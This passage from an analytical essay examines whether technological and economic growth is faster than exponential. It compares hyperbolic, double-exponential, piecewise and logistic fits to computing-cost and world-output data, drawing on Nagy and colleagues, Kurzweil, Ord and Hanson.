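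Nordhaus's piecewise exponential, which breaks around the Second World War, describes his data well, but a forecaster who accepts one break has no obvious reason to rule out another next year. Nagy and colleagues therefore expected piecewise fits to predict poorly.

### A sequence of shrinking doublings

Forecasters often describe acceleration by saying that each doubling takes, for example, 10 percent less time than the one before. This specifies a hyperbola, although it sounds like a modest adjustment to an exponential trend.

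Let the first doubling take time T, and let each later one take r times as long as the one before, so that r is the doubling ratio. The doublings take T, rT, r²T and so on. Call the time for n of them S:

S = T + rT + r²T + … + r^(n−1)T

Multiplying S by r moves every term one place along. Subtracting rS from S therefore cancels everything except the first term of one sum and the last term of the other, which leaves S(1 − r) = T − r^n T, or

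S = T(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

When r is 1, the doublings all take the same time and S is nT. When r is below 1, r^n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so S never exceeds T/(1 − r), even with infinitely many doublings. Ord illustrates this with an example of Solomonoff's, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on, for a total of four years.

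The link to the hyperbolic formula takes one step. Raising both sides of the formula to the power λ gives

y^λ = 1 + λ(α + βt)

The right-hand side is a straight line in t. Each time y doubles, y^λ is multiplied by 2^λ, so the change in y^λ over each doubling is 2^λ times the change over the previous one. Since the line has a constant slope, the time needed changes by the same factor, so r = 2^λ. A fixed doubling ratio of 0.9 corresponds to λ = −0.152, and a ratio of 0.5, as in Solomonoff's example, to λ = −1.

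With T = 4 months, the formula gives these times in months:

| Doublings | Size reached | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 | r = 1 | r = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 128 | 20.9 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 26.1 | 32.1 | 40.0 | 50.3 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 35.1 | 51.3 | 80.0 | 132.3 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 40.0 | 80.0 | Never | Never |

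By month 40, the exponential has doubled ten times, while the curve with r = 0.9 has doubled infinitely many times and reached its singularity. The time to the singularity is inversely proportional to 1 − r, so raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it to 80 months. At r = 0.98, it would be 200 months.

The starting level and the threshold have little effect on the forecast date when r is well below 1. With r = 0.9, a thousandfold rise takes 26 months and a trillionfold rise takes 39.4 months. titotal made this point about the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, one version of which shortens each doubling by 10 percent. With that forecast's central values, a model that could at first do only one-nanosecond tasks would still reach trillion-year tasks before the end of 2029. For any date after the singularity, the formula returns a complex number, which has no meaning as a task length.

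A forecaster can still use a hyperbola as an approximation over a limited range. But the forecast then depends mostly on the choice of r, which the forecaster has to justify separately from the current level and the current doubling time.

### How alike the curves look at first

After three doublings, an eightfold rise, the fastest and slowest columns of the table are 1.8 months apart. The curves are harder to tell apart in real data than this gap suggests, because an analyst estimates the doubling time from the same data and can adjust it to suit each curve. For example, an exponential with a doubling time of 3.6 months starts at the same point as the r = 0.9 hyperbola, meets it again at the third doubling, and never differs from it by more than 9 percent in between.

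The next table compares the five curves, using constants chosen so that they all complete three doublings at nearly the same time. The piecewise exponential changes its growth rate after the first doubling, the double exponential completes its first two doublings at the same times as the hyperbola, and the logistic has a ceiling at 1,024 times the starting level.

| Curve | Months to 3 doublings | Months to 7 doublings | Months to 20 doublings |
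|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, r = 0.9 | 10.8 | 20.9 | 35.1 |
| Double exponential | 10.9 | 21.6 | 43.5 |
| Piecewise exponential | 10.8 | 24.5 | 69.0 |
| Exponential | 10.8 | 25.3 | 72.3 |
| Logistic | 10.9 | 26.0 | Never |

An analyst with seven doublings of good data could probably separate the two accelerating curves from the other three. Separating the hyperbola from the double exponential would still be very hard, because they reach a 128-fold rise less than a month apart. Yet when the hyperbola reaches infinity at month 40, the double exponential has doubled about 17 times.

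The logistic is just as hard to rule out early on. Its growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has used up, so at an eighth of the ceiling its growth rate is only an eighth lower than at the start. A good exponential fit up to that point therefore gives almost no information about whether a ceiling is three doublings away or thirty. Nagy and colleagues saw this in historical data, where their fitted curves stayed close together over the years the data covered and diverged widely afterwards.

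### The third-derivative test

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes a test for acceleration that does not require choosing a curve. The first derivative of a quantity is its speed of change, the second is its acceleration, and the third is the rate at which that acceleration changes, which Orban calls a "jolt". He defines superexponential growth as growth with a positive third derivative.

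A plain exponential also has a positive third derivative. If y = e^(gt), the third derivative is g³e^(gt), which is positive whenever y is growing. The same pattern appears in yearly values that double each year, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The differences between neighbouring values are 1, 2, 4, 8, the differences between those are 1, 2, 4, and the third differences are 1, 2. All of these are positive, even though the doubling time is constant.

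Curves whose growth rate is falling can also pass the test. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 have third differences of 6, but they grow eightfold in the first year and about twofold in the last. A logistic curve's doubling time lengthens from the start, yet its third derivative is positive until the curve reaches 21 percent of its ceiling, and again above 79 percent, where the curve is levelling off.

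Orban concedes part of this. He separates his definition from the ordinary meaning of "faster than exponential", and he calls a positive third derivative necessary but not sufficient for shrinking doubling times. Even that claims too much. If g is the growth rate, g′ its rate of change and g″ the rate at which g′ changes, then the third derivative divided by y equals

g³ + 3gg′ + g″

Doubling times shrink when g′ is positive. If g′ is positive but falling sharply, g″ can be negative enough to make the whole sum negative.

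A more direct test than the third difference is whether the growth rate is rising, which appears as an upward bend on a logarithmic scale. This test is also less sensitive to noise. The third difference of a yearly series combines four values with weights of 1, 3, 3 and 1, so independent errors of equal size produce an error about 4.5 times as large. The bend on a logarithmic scale combines three values with weights of 1, 2 and 1, so the error is only about 2.4 times as large.

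One of Orban's measures could be adapted. He multiplies the third derivative by y and divides the result by the product of the first two derivatives. This ratio is exactly 1 for an exponential, about 1.3 for the hyperbola with r = 0.9, and one third for the cubes. Comparing it with 1 would sort these three curves correctly, but checking only whether it is positive would not.

Orban used simulated series to test a detector based on his approach. When noise was low, it found 95 percent of the jolts he had built into the data, with false alarms in 5 percent of cases. When noise was high, it found 85 percent, with false alarms in 15 percent of cases. He did not apply it to real measurements of AI progress, and says that suitable data do not yet exist.

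### Successive technologies

When several curves fit the data equally well, a forecaster can choose among them by considering how technologies replace each other. A single technology's performance often follows an S-curve (a sigmoid), which rises almost exponentially and then levels off. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years, and each multiplies performance by ten over its lifetime. On a logarithmic scale, performance then rises in equal steps. If the S-curves overlap, the steps blur into a nearly straight line with a doubling time of about three years. The line bends upward if new technologies start arriving at shorter intervals, and goes flat if they stop arriving.

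*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proves a related result for the product of a fixed number of sigmoids that level off one after another at equal intervals. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Before any factor levels off, they all grow exponentially, and so does the product. As each factor levels off, the product's growth rate falls by that factor's share, and the product stops growing when the last one levels off.

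With ten equal parts, the doubling time is about 11 percent longer than it was originally once one part has levelled off, and 25 percent longer once two have. Scatter in the data could hide changes of that size for a long time. The slowdown is much sharper near the end, because when only two parts are still growing and one levels off, the doubling time doubles.

Ge and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They treat a model's ability as the product of its basic training and its "reasoning", the later training that teaches it to work through a problem in steps. They argue that progress in basic training slowed while reasoning kept total ability rising, and they support this with a sigmoid fitted to METR's task lengths. They acknowledge that multiplying the two parts is an assumption that still needs testing. Their model includes only these two technologies, so it must eventually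 level off. The fitted curve cannot be used to predict whether AI research will produce a third.

When several quantities each grow exponentially, their product does too. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold growth a year. The annual growth rate of effective compute rises only if at least one of these three factors rises.

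### Feedback and diminishing returns

A growth rate can rise if the quantity contributes to its own growth. Ord starts from an equation that economists commonly use for this, in which A is the ability of AI systems, k is a constant and the exponent p measures how strongly today's ability speeds up further progress:

dA/dt = kA^p

Suppose A grows at a rate proportional to A^p. Growth is exponential if p is 1, a power of time if p is between 0 and 1, and hyperbolic if p is above 1. The doubling ratio, which is each doubling time divided by the one before it, is 2^(1−p), so a p of only 1.15 gives a ratio of about 0.9. A small error in measuring p can therefore change the forecast from a constant doubling time to a singularity, in which A becomes infinite at a finite date.

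The economist Charles Jones's model of research gives one way to get p above 1. It includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output because they duplicate each other's work, and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If AI systems do the research, every gain in their efficiency also lets the same chips run more of them. With hardware fixed, p is then 1 + a − b, where output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power a, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

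For example, if a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, then p is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If b is 0.8 instead, p is 0.9 and each doubling takes 7 percent more time. The same feedback loop can produce explosive growth or a gradual slowdown, depending on b, which economists can estimate only roughly.

Assuming the equation dA/dt = kA^p also rules out some curves, such as the double exponential, because every superexponential curve that satisfies the equation has a singularity. A double exponential, which has none, arises if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, so that dA/dt is proportional to A ln A. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this form, partly because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

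Ord's main objection to singularities concerns the generation time, his term for how long one round of improvement takes. Suppose AI systems design their successors and each round takes at least a month. Only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability on that date is finite. Growth can still be superexponential if the gains get larger from round to round. A singularity requires the rounds to shorten toward zero fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's example.

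This argument about feedback loops gives a reason to doubt the later part of a hyperbolic curve, but not its description of past data. Training a model or building a chip factory takes time, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If generation times reached a minimum while each round still multiplied ability by the same factor, growth would settle into a faster exponential. He describes a possible path that starts as an exponential at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI takes over, continues as a faster exponential and then levels off. A forecaster who observed only the accelerating phase could easily fit a hyperbola to it and wrongly predict a singularity.

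Nagy and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve feedback. In their model, an innovation needs many separate parts and arrives when the last one is ready. The technology's cost falls as the probability that the innovation has arrived approaches one. If there is a latest possible date for the parts to be ready, λ is negative and the singularity falls on that date. Without such a date, growth is exponential or slower, depending on how likely very long delays are. The model allows λ to be negative, zero or positive, but it produces acceleration by assuming a deadline, and a forecaster would need separate evidence that one exists.

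### Limits and units

No computer can perform infinitely many operations per second, so a hyperbola fitted to computing speed must fail before it reaches its singularity. Physics limits computing speed, but rising costs may stop the trend sooner. Nagy and colleagues cite the investor Steve Jurvetson's 2004 observation that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. Genewein and colleagues expect that, in a finite system, obstacles usually slow hyperbolic growth long before the singularity and turn it into an S-curve. They consider it unknown at what point this would happen for AI systems that improve AI research.

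A limit on the quantity itself makes the curve flatten, a limit on its growth rate makes the curve exponential, and a limit on its yearly increase makes the curve a straight line on a linear scale. But a curve that fails early may still hold over a large range of values before then. The r = 0.9 hyperbola in the tables completes its first 20 doublings in 35 months. If it failed then, it would have correctly described a millionfold rise, which may be all a forecaster needs.

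Diminishing returns can also enter when an analyst converts one quantity into another. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before, the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate would produce one step a year. Ability would then grow linearly while compute grew exponentially.

The choice of unit can have the same effect even when the underlying progress is identical. Elo chess ratings are based on the logarithm of the odds that one player beats another. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means that their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one, so a claim that AI ability is growing superexponentially means little unless the analyst names the unit.

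If a growth curve becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so switching to a logarithm doesn't remove the singularity. Switching to a measure that has a maximum can remove it. Ord gives the example of a machine's average time between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine stops making mistakes, while the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100 percent. He regards METR's time horizon as a similar measure. On that view, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, but the systems could still lack abilities that those tests leave out.

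## Estimating a faster-than-exponential fit to computing data

In 2006 the engineering researchers Koh and Magee published a large historical database on information technology. They fitted straight lines to it on a logarithmic scale and concluded that progress had been roughly exponential. Nagy and colleagues relaxed two of the assumptions behind those lines and found acceleration in every series in the same data.

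### The six series

Koh and Magee grouped devices by what they do, so that one series could cover several technologies. For example, punch cards and magnetic disks are in the same series because both store information. They used three functions, each with one measure of performance and one of performance per 2004 dollar.

| Function | Performance | Performance per dollar | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
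| Storage | Information per unit volume | Information per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transmission | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | MIPS | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept only the record points, and they dropped one computer from 2001 after Magee confirmed that its published figures were wrong.

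The per-dollar measures matter most for the cost of automation, because raw speed also rises when someone pays for a bigger machine. The six series overlap, since one machine can set a record on both measures of its function, so six findings of acceleration are weaker evidence than six independent findings would be.

### Two assumptions that fail

Koh and Magee used the standard regression for exponential growth:

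ln y(t) = α + βt + ε(t)

Here α and β set the height and slope of the line, and ε(t) is the error, the distance of each point from the line. The method assumes that the trend is straight on a logarithmic scale and that the errors are independent of each other, have the same spread over time, and follow a normal distribution. Nagy and colleagues examined the errors left over from the straight-line fits and found that the first two assumptions did not hold.

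To relax the first, they replaced the line with the family of curves whose shape depends on λ:

ln y(t) = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε(t)

Growth is exponential when λ is zero, so an analyst can test for it by estimating λ and checking whether zero lies within the margin of error. Statisticians more often use the same family to transform the data until a straight line fits. Nagy and colleagues left the data on the logarithmic scale and let the curve bend, so each error is still the percentage by which a point lies above or below the curve.

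### Errors that persist

If a good design or a generous budget puts one year's best computer above the trend, the next year's best will probably be above it too, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. Keeping only records strengthens this correlation, because a machine has to beat the last record to enter the series.

Nagy and colleagues therefore let errors resemble each other, and let the resemblance fade with time. In their model, the correlation between two errors is

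e^(−gap/ρ)

where the gap is the number of years between the two points and ρ (rho) is a constant estimated from the data. If ρ were ten years, errors one year apart would have a correlation of 0.90, and errors 30 years apart a correlation of only 0.05. The researchers also tried three other shapes for the decay, and this one fitted best.

Ignoring the correlation makes the results look much more certain than they are. Ordinary regression treats every point as independent evidence about the slope, although neighbouring points largely repeat each other. For a series with one point a year for a century and a ρ of ten years, the true standard error of the slope is nearly four times the one ordinary regression gives. If the regression gives a growth rate of 30 percent, give or take 1 percentage point, the margin should be almost 4 points.

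The same mistake can produce false evidence of acceleration. A series that drifts above a straight line for its first 20 years, below it for the next 60 and above it again at the end appears to bend upward. If errors were independent, such long runs on one side of the line would be very unlikely unless the trend bent, but persistent errors can produce them by chance.

A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a forum post about long-run economic growth, argues that any curve "fits" if the analyst assumes nothing about the errors. Even the outline of the Manhattan skyline would fit, because the error term absorbs every discrepancy. Standard errors and significance tests depend on what the analyst assumes about that term.

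Nagy and colleagues' model assumes that the series eventually returns to its curve after every deviation. If a breakthrough permanently raises the performance of all later machines, the series never returns to that curve, and even the model's wider margins of error are too narrow.

### The estimates of λ

With both changes, λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. This suggests that doubling times shrank in storage, transmission and calculation, even after allowing for persistent errors.

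The size of λ also determines how fast growth accelerates, since under this formula the doubling time falls by 0.693 × |λ| years every year. If λ were −0.1, that would be about 25 days a year, and a doubling time of two years would reach zero after 29 years, when the formula reaches infinity. With an interval for λ from −0.05 to −0.15, a forecaster could be confident that growth accelerated, but this singularity could be anywhere from 19 to 58 years away. Nagy and colleagues calculated a singularity date with a standard error for each series, and judged the uncertainties much too large for any of the dates to be meaningful.

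Three of the four researchers nevertheless thought the singularity deserved attention. In *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argue that critics such as Kurzweil missed the point when they dismissed hyperbolas because infinite knowledge is impossible. They take a hyperbolic trend to imply that growth must switch to some other pattern before the singularity date. This is correct, but it is a weak prediction when the date is so uncertain. Exponential growth can't continue forever either, so a hyperbola helps a forecaster only if it indicates roughly when the change will come.

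### Comparing four curves

A negative λ shows only that the hyperbola describes the data better than the exponential, so Nagy and colleagues also fitted a piecewise exponential with one break and a double exponential. They determined the date of the break by computer. The investor Steve Jurvetson had warned them that people who pick the segments themselves can make the data support any story they like.

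A curve with more adjustable constants will usually fit more closely even if it is wrong. Two standard scores, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), correct for this by adding a penalty for each constant:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

k is the number of constants, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data would be if the fitted curve were true. Lower scores are better. An extra constant adds 2 to the AIC and ln n to the BIC, so the BIC penalizes extra constants more for any series with at least eight points. With 60 points, one more constant improves the BIC only if it makes the data at least √60, or about 7.7, times as probable.

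The researchers got similar results from both scores and preferred the BIC because it penalizes extra constants more heavily. Each count of constants below includes the spread of the errors and ρ.

| Curve | Constants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Significantly worse than the hyperbola and the piecewise exponential in all six series |
| Hyperbola | 5 | Worse BIC than the piecewise exponential in five series |
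| Double exponential | 5 | Worse BIC than the hyperbola in four series |
| Piecewise exponential | 6 | Best of these last two comparisons overall, but worse than the hyperbola for kilobits per second |

The data reject a single growth rate for the whole period, but the differences among the three accelerating curves were too small to rank them with any confidence.

Nagy and colleagues compared one exponential with two using a likelihood ratio test, which assesses whether the better fit justifies the two extra constants. The usual tables for this test are unreliable when one of those constants is the date of a break, because the date has no meaning if there was no break. Searching for the best date also gives the piecewise curve many chances to fit well by luck. If the researchers used the usual tables, their p-values are somewhat too small. The test of λ does not have this problem.

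The piecewise exponential and the hyperbola fit the data about equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts. On the piecewise curve, growth sped up once and then continued at a constant rate, so a forecast should extend the recent doubling time, whereas on the hyperbola growth is still speeding up. Because the data don't favor either curve, this work doesn't prove that computing keeps accelerating.

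Other researchers still treat constant rates as the norm. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) holds that individual technologies improve exponentially over the long term, and that S-curves appear only in short segments. It cites Nordhaus as well as Koh and Magee. But Nordhaus's data have a wartime break, so they support a constant rate only in the later period, and only loosely.

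The two positions are compatible if each technology improves at its own constant rate and newer technologies improve faster. On a log scale, punch cards could then follow a straight line and magnetic disks a steeper one, while the combined series bends upward. To forecast further acceleration, an analyst would have to expect another technology that improves even faster.

Data from the next few years showed no further acceleration. MIRI extended Koh and Magee's figures to 2014 and found that MIPS per dollar was still growing exponentially. Hard-drive capacity per dollar had grown exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand damaged several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat. Such a disruption delays the cost reductions a forecast predicts, even though it isn't evidence of a technical limit.

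Growth in computer memory capacity slowed for technical reasons. According to a textbook passage that MIRI quotes, the capacity of new memory chips doubled every 1.5 years for two decades, then every two years from 1998, and only once in the four years from 2006 to 2010.

### A derivation from the timing of innovations

Nagy and colleagues derived the λ family from their model in which an innovation arrives when its last part is ready. The derivation starts with a formula for cost.

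Let F(t) be the probability that an innovation has arrived by time t. They assumed that its cost depends on time only through F, that the cost falls as F rises, and that it is never negative. They also assumed that the costs of independent technologies add up. The probability that two independent technologies have both arrived is the product of their separate probabilities, so the cost formula has to turn products into sums. Only the logarithm does this, which gives

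cost = −ln F(t)

up to a constant factor. If F is 0.5, the cost is 0.69. If a product needs two such technologies, F is 0.25 and the cost is 1.39, twice as much.

Performance is one divided by cost. When F is 0.9, performance is 9.5, and when F is 0.99, it is 99.5. Once F is close to 1, performance is almost exactly one divided by the probability that the innovation has not yet arrived. If that probability halves every two years, performance doubles every two years.

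The remaining step gives F a shape. Since the innovation has to wait for its last part, its arrival time is the maximum of many random times. A standard theorem states that, under broad conditions, the maximum of many independent random quantities follows one of three distributions. A single formula covers all of them:

F(t) = exp(−(1 + λ(α + βt))^(−1/λ))

Taking −ln F removes the outer exponential, and dividing one by the result gives

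y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

This is the curve they had fitted.

The mathematics is sound, but the economic assumptions are hard to defend. Nothing in the argument explains why the price of a computer should equal the logarithm of a probability. The derivation also uses one distribution for more than a century of different innovations, from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. It requires the parts to be largely independent, even though engineers use each generation of computers to design the next.

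### Kurzweil's curve and its record

Ray Kurzweil had already drawn the best-known accelerating curve for computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He also assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Then he added the resources spent on computing, which grow exponentially at a rate c, and multiplied the two effects together:

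dW/dt = k e^(ct) W

The growth rate of W is now k e^(ct), which itself rises at the rate c. The result is a double exponential.

His fit to the machines of the twentieth century, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The implied doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. The last figure is close to Nordhaus's estimate of 1.1 years for the decade from 1995. The formula's growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or 1.2 percent a year. In Kurzweil's derivation, spending on computing grows at that same rate, but actual spending grew far faster in the twentieth century. His two assumptions therefore don't explain the curve, though it may still describe the data.

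Kurzweil put the human brain at 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and one cent would buy it around 2037. Around 2049, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of ten billion brains. He also gave a figure of 10^19 for simulating every neuron in more detail. On his curve, $1,000 would buy this thousandfold higher amount only about nine years after the first, in 2031. At a constant doubling time of 2.5 years, the thousandfold increase would take 25 years.

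The first date has passed, and hardware fell far short of the prediction. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists prices and speeds for 2023. The last row of the table gives the best value in Epoch AI's newest series, converted to 8-bit operations.

| Hardware | Operations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600, 2023, 32-bit | 8.0 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | About 130-fold |
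| Nvidia H100, 2023, 8-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^16 | About 80-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 2023, sparse 8-bit | 8.3 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^16 | About 13-fold |
| Best chip in Epoch AI's series, end of 2025, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^17 | About 240-fold |

The RTX 4090 figure, a sparse speed, is the most favourable to Kurzweil. The chip from 2025 had the performance per dollar that his curve gives for 2018, so it was about seven years behind the curve. Neither inflation since 2005 nor a twofold allowance for sparse speeds would come close to closing the gap. These misses are large, but smaller ones would be hard to judge because MIRI could not find Kurzweil's data sources or establish whether he had corrected for inflation.

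He had also used a 2002 industry roadmap to extend the trend in processor clock speed to 2016. According to MIRI, actual speeds fell well short of that projection.

### The 2023 refit

The forum post's writer added one new point, the RX 7600, to Kurzweil's chart and concluded that the curve still held after 123 years. He fitted a double exponential to the chart by eye and got a current doubling time of 0.93 years. He expected computing per dollar to improve roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with 10-fold under an ordinary exponential.

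The writer's 1,000-fold figure doesn't follow from his doubling time of 0.93 years, which gives about 180-fold growth over seven years. Kurzweil's formula, in which the doubling time shrinks, gives about 260-fold over the same years. When a commenter asked how the curve could yield 1,000-fold, the writer replied that he had read about three orders of magnitude off the plot and would guess at least two. By 2030 the two curves differ by a factor nearer 20 than 100.

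Fitting by eye also explains how he could regard the RX 7600 as on trend when it lies about 130-fold below Kurzweil's formula. The formula rises by 21 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2023, so a 130-fold gap is only about a tenth of the height of a logarithmic chart covering that range. He also fitted his equation to Kurzweil's curve instead of to data from the machines, so there are no residuals to examine and no margin of error for the result. The speeds he compared mix different numerical precisions and types of operation.

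A former chip designer objected in the comments that progress had slowed. Using Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware, he counted how long each 100-fold improvement had taken. Kurzweil's formula gives quite different gains for the same periods:

| Period | Years | Gain in the list | Gain on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | 6 | Over 100-fold | About 30-fold |
| 2003–2012 | 9 | 100-fold | About 290-fold |
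| 2012–2023 | 11 | 100-fold | About 2,500-fold |

The implied doubling time rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7, whereas under a faster-than-exponential curve it should fall. Three intervals from one list are weak evidence, although the doubtful 2015 price in that list does not affect them.

Other commenters raised physical limits. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. One commenter thought real devices would need at least a hundred times that minimum to overcome thermal noise. The writer answered that his measure is performance per dollar, so it can improve through cheaper manufacturing even if chips get no faster. This is a fair reply about the purchase price of chips, but a weaker one about the cost of running a task, because a cheap chip still uses electricity.

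Cheaper manufacturing also has limits. One commenter cited reports that profit made up 80 to 90 percent of what Nvidia charged, and calculated that competition could raise performance per dollar tenfold. The chip designer replied that such estimates leave out the cost of research and possibly of testing and packaging. He added that AMD, which made the RX 7600, had earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023. In any case, a cut in margins would raise performance per dollar once, without affecting its later growth.

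The writer's main defence was that studies finding doubling times of two to three years cover only one technology, the GPU. He argued that any single technology follows an S-curve, so data from a short period can show it flattening while the long-term trend continues in the technology that replaces it. Jurvetson makes the same argument in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) and adds that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the long-term trend.

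The argument could be right, and it would explain why a GPU series looks slower than a century of computing. But forecasters could use it to explain away any slowdown, since they can always say that the next technology is about to arrive. The chip designer's figures also start with a system built from Intel Pentium Pro processors and end with a graphics card, so they already span one change of technology. A defender could reply that both are integrated circuits, but then a single technology has lasted since the 1960s, and the fast growth of the 1980s and 1990s happened without a new one.

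The writer also claimed that anyone who used an exponential to make ten-year forecasts at any point in the last century would have been consistently wrong, by a growing margin. Nordhaus's figures contradict this for the postwar period. Starting in 1955, a forecaster who extended each decade's doubling time into the next would have predicted too much progress in four decades out of five. Only the 1985 forecast would have been too low, though by a very large factor.

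By the end of 2025, about two and a half of the post's seven years had passed. Growth by that point would be 2.3-fold on a path to 10-fold by 2030, 6.4-fold with a doubling time of 0.93 years, and 12-fold on a path to 1,000-fold by 2030. The spending-weighted average in Epoch AI's series grew 49 percent a year, or 2.7-fold over two and a half years, which is much closer to the 2.3-fold growth of the ordinary exponential. The comparison is rough because that average depends on what buyers choose as well as what manufacturers offer.

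From mid-2024, the same average nearly doubled every year, about the pace the post predicted. If that pace lasted until mid-2030, the total gain since 2023 would be about 60-fold. Reaching 1,000-fold by then would require doubling roughly every six months.

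## Reading shrinking doubling times in world output

Estimates of world output go back two million years, compared with little more than a century for data on computing. Both records leave open whether growth sped up in a few steps or has been accelerating all along. The earliest doublings of world output may have taken millennia, but *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Some researchers extrapolate from this history to another great acceleration within the century, and they usually suspect that AI would cause it.

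### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided history into "modes", each with its own constant growth rate. In his May 2000 revision, he used 54 estimates of world output, most from the economic historian Brad De Long. One of his two models adds four exponentials, so a fast-growing term can start too small to notice and still dominate the total thousands of years later.

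A plain sum makes each changeover fairly abrupt. Hanson therefore preferred a second model, which combines an old economy x and a new economy y with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the CES model is an ordinary sum. When a is large, the economy switches almost at once to whichever part is bigger, and when a is close to zero, the switch is very gradual. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labor, and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which helped each other. With three modes, the CES model has as many adjustable constants as the sum of four exponentials and fits slightly better.

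| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth in output during mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150-fold | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250-fold | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140-fold | Over 580-fold |

Hanson forecast the next growth mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speed-up factors gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This narrow range may be less precise than it looks because it comes from only three transitions. For the first, Hanson compared hunting with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, and he admitted that brain size isn't directly comparable with output.

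His dates for the transition are much vaguer. If the industrial mode multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as brain growth did, the next would arrive in 2072. Another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to data that ended in 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

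Growth since 2000 also casts doubt on the CES model. In the model, when the old and new economies contribute equally, the overall growth rate is the average of their two rates. Hanson puts that moment in 2020. Industry's rate is 11 percent a year and farming's is close to zero, so the world economy should have been growing about 5.5 percent a year by then. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.6 percent a year. The figures Hanson used also include an allowance for better products, but this adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year, since De Long set it at a factor of four between 1800 and 2000.

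### How the forecast moved from years to days

In a June 1998 notice, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson expected the next mode to double output in one month to four years. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he gave a doubling time "measured in days". Most of this change came from replacing the sum of exponentials with the CES formula.

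The evidence is in a March 2000 draft, whose tables Finney (2000) quoted in a mailing-list reply. In its sum-of-exponentials model, the current doubling time is 15 years and the past speed-ups range from about 4-fold to 160-fold. Dividing 15 years by these factors gives a range from about five weeks to four years. This is almost exactly the 1998 range, so Hanson probably used the same model then.

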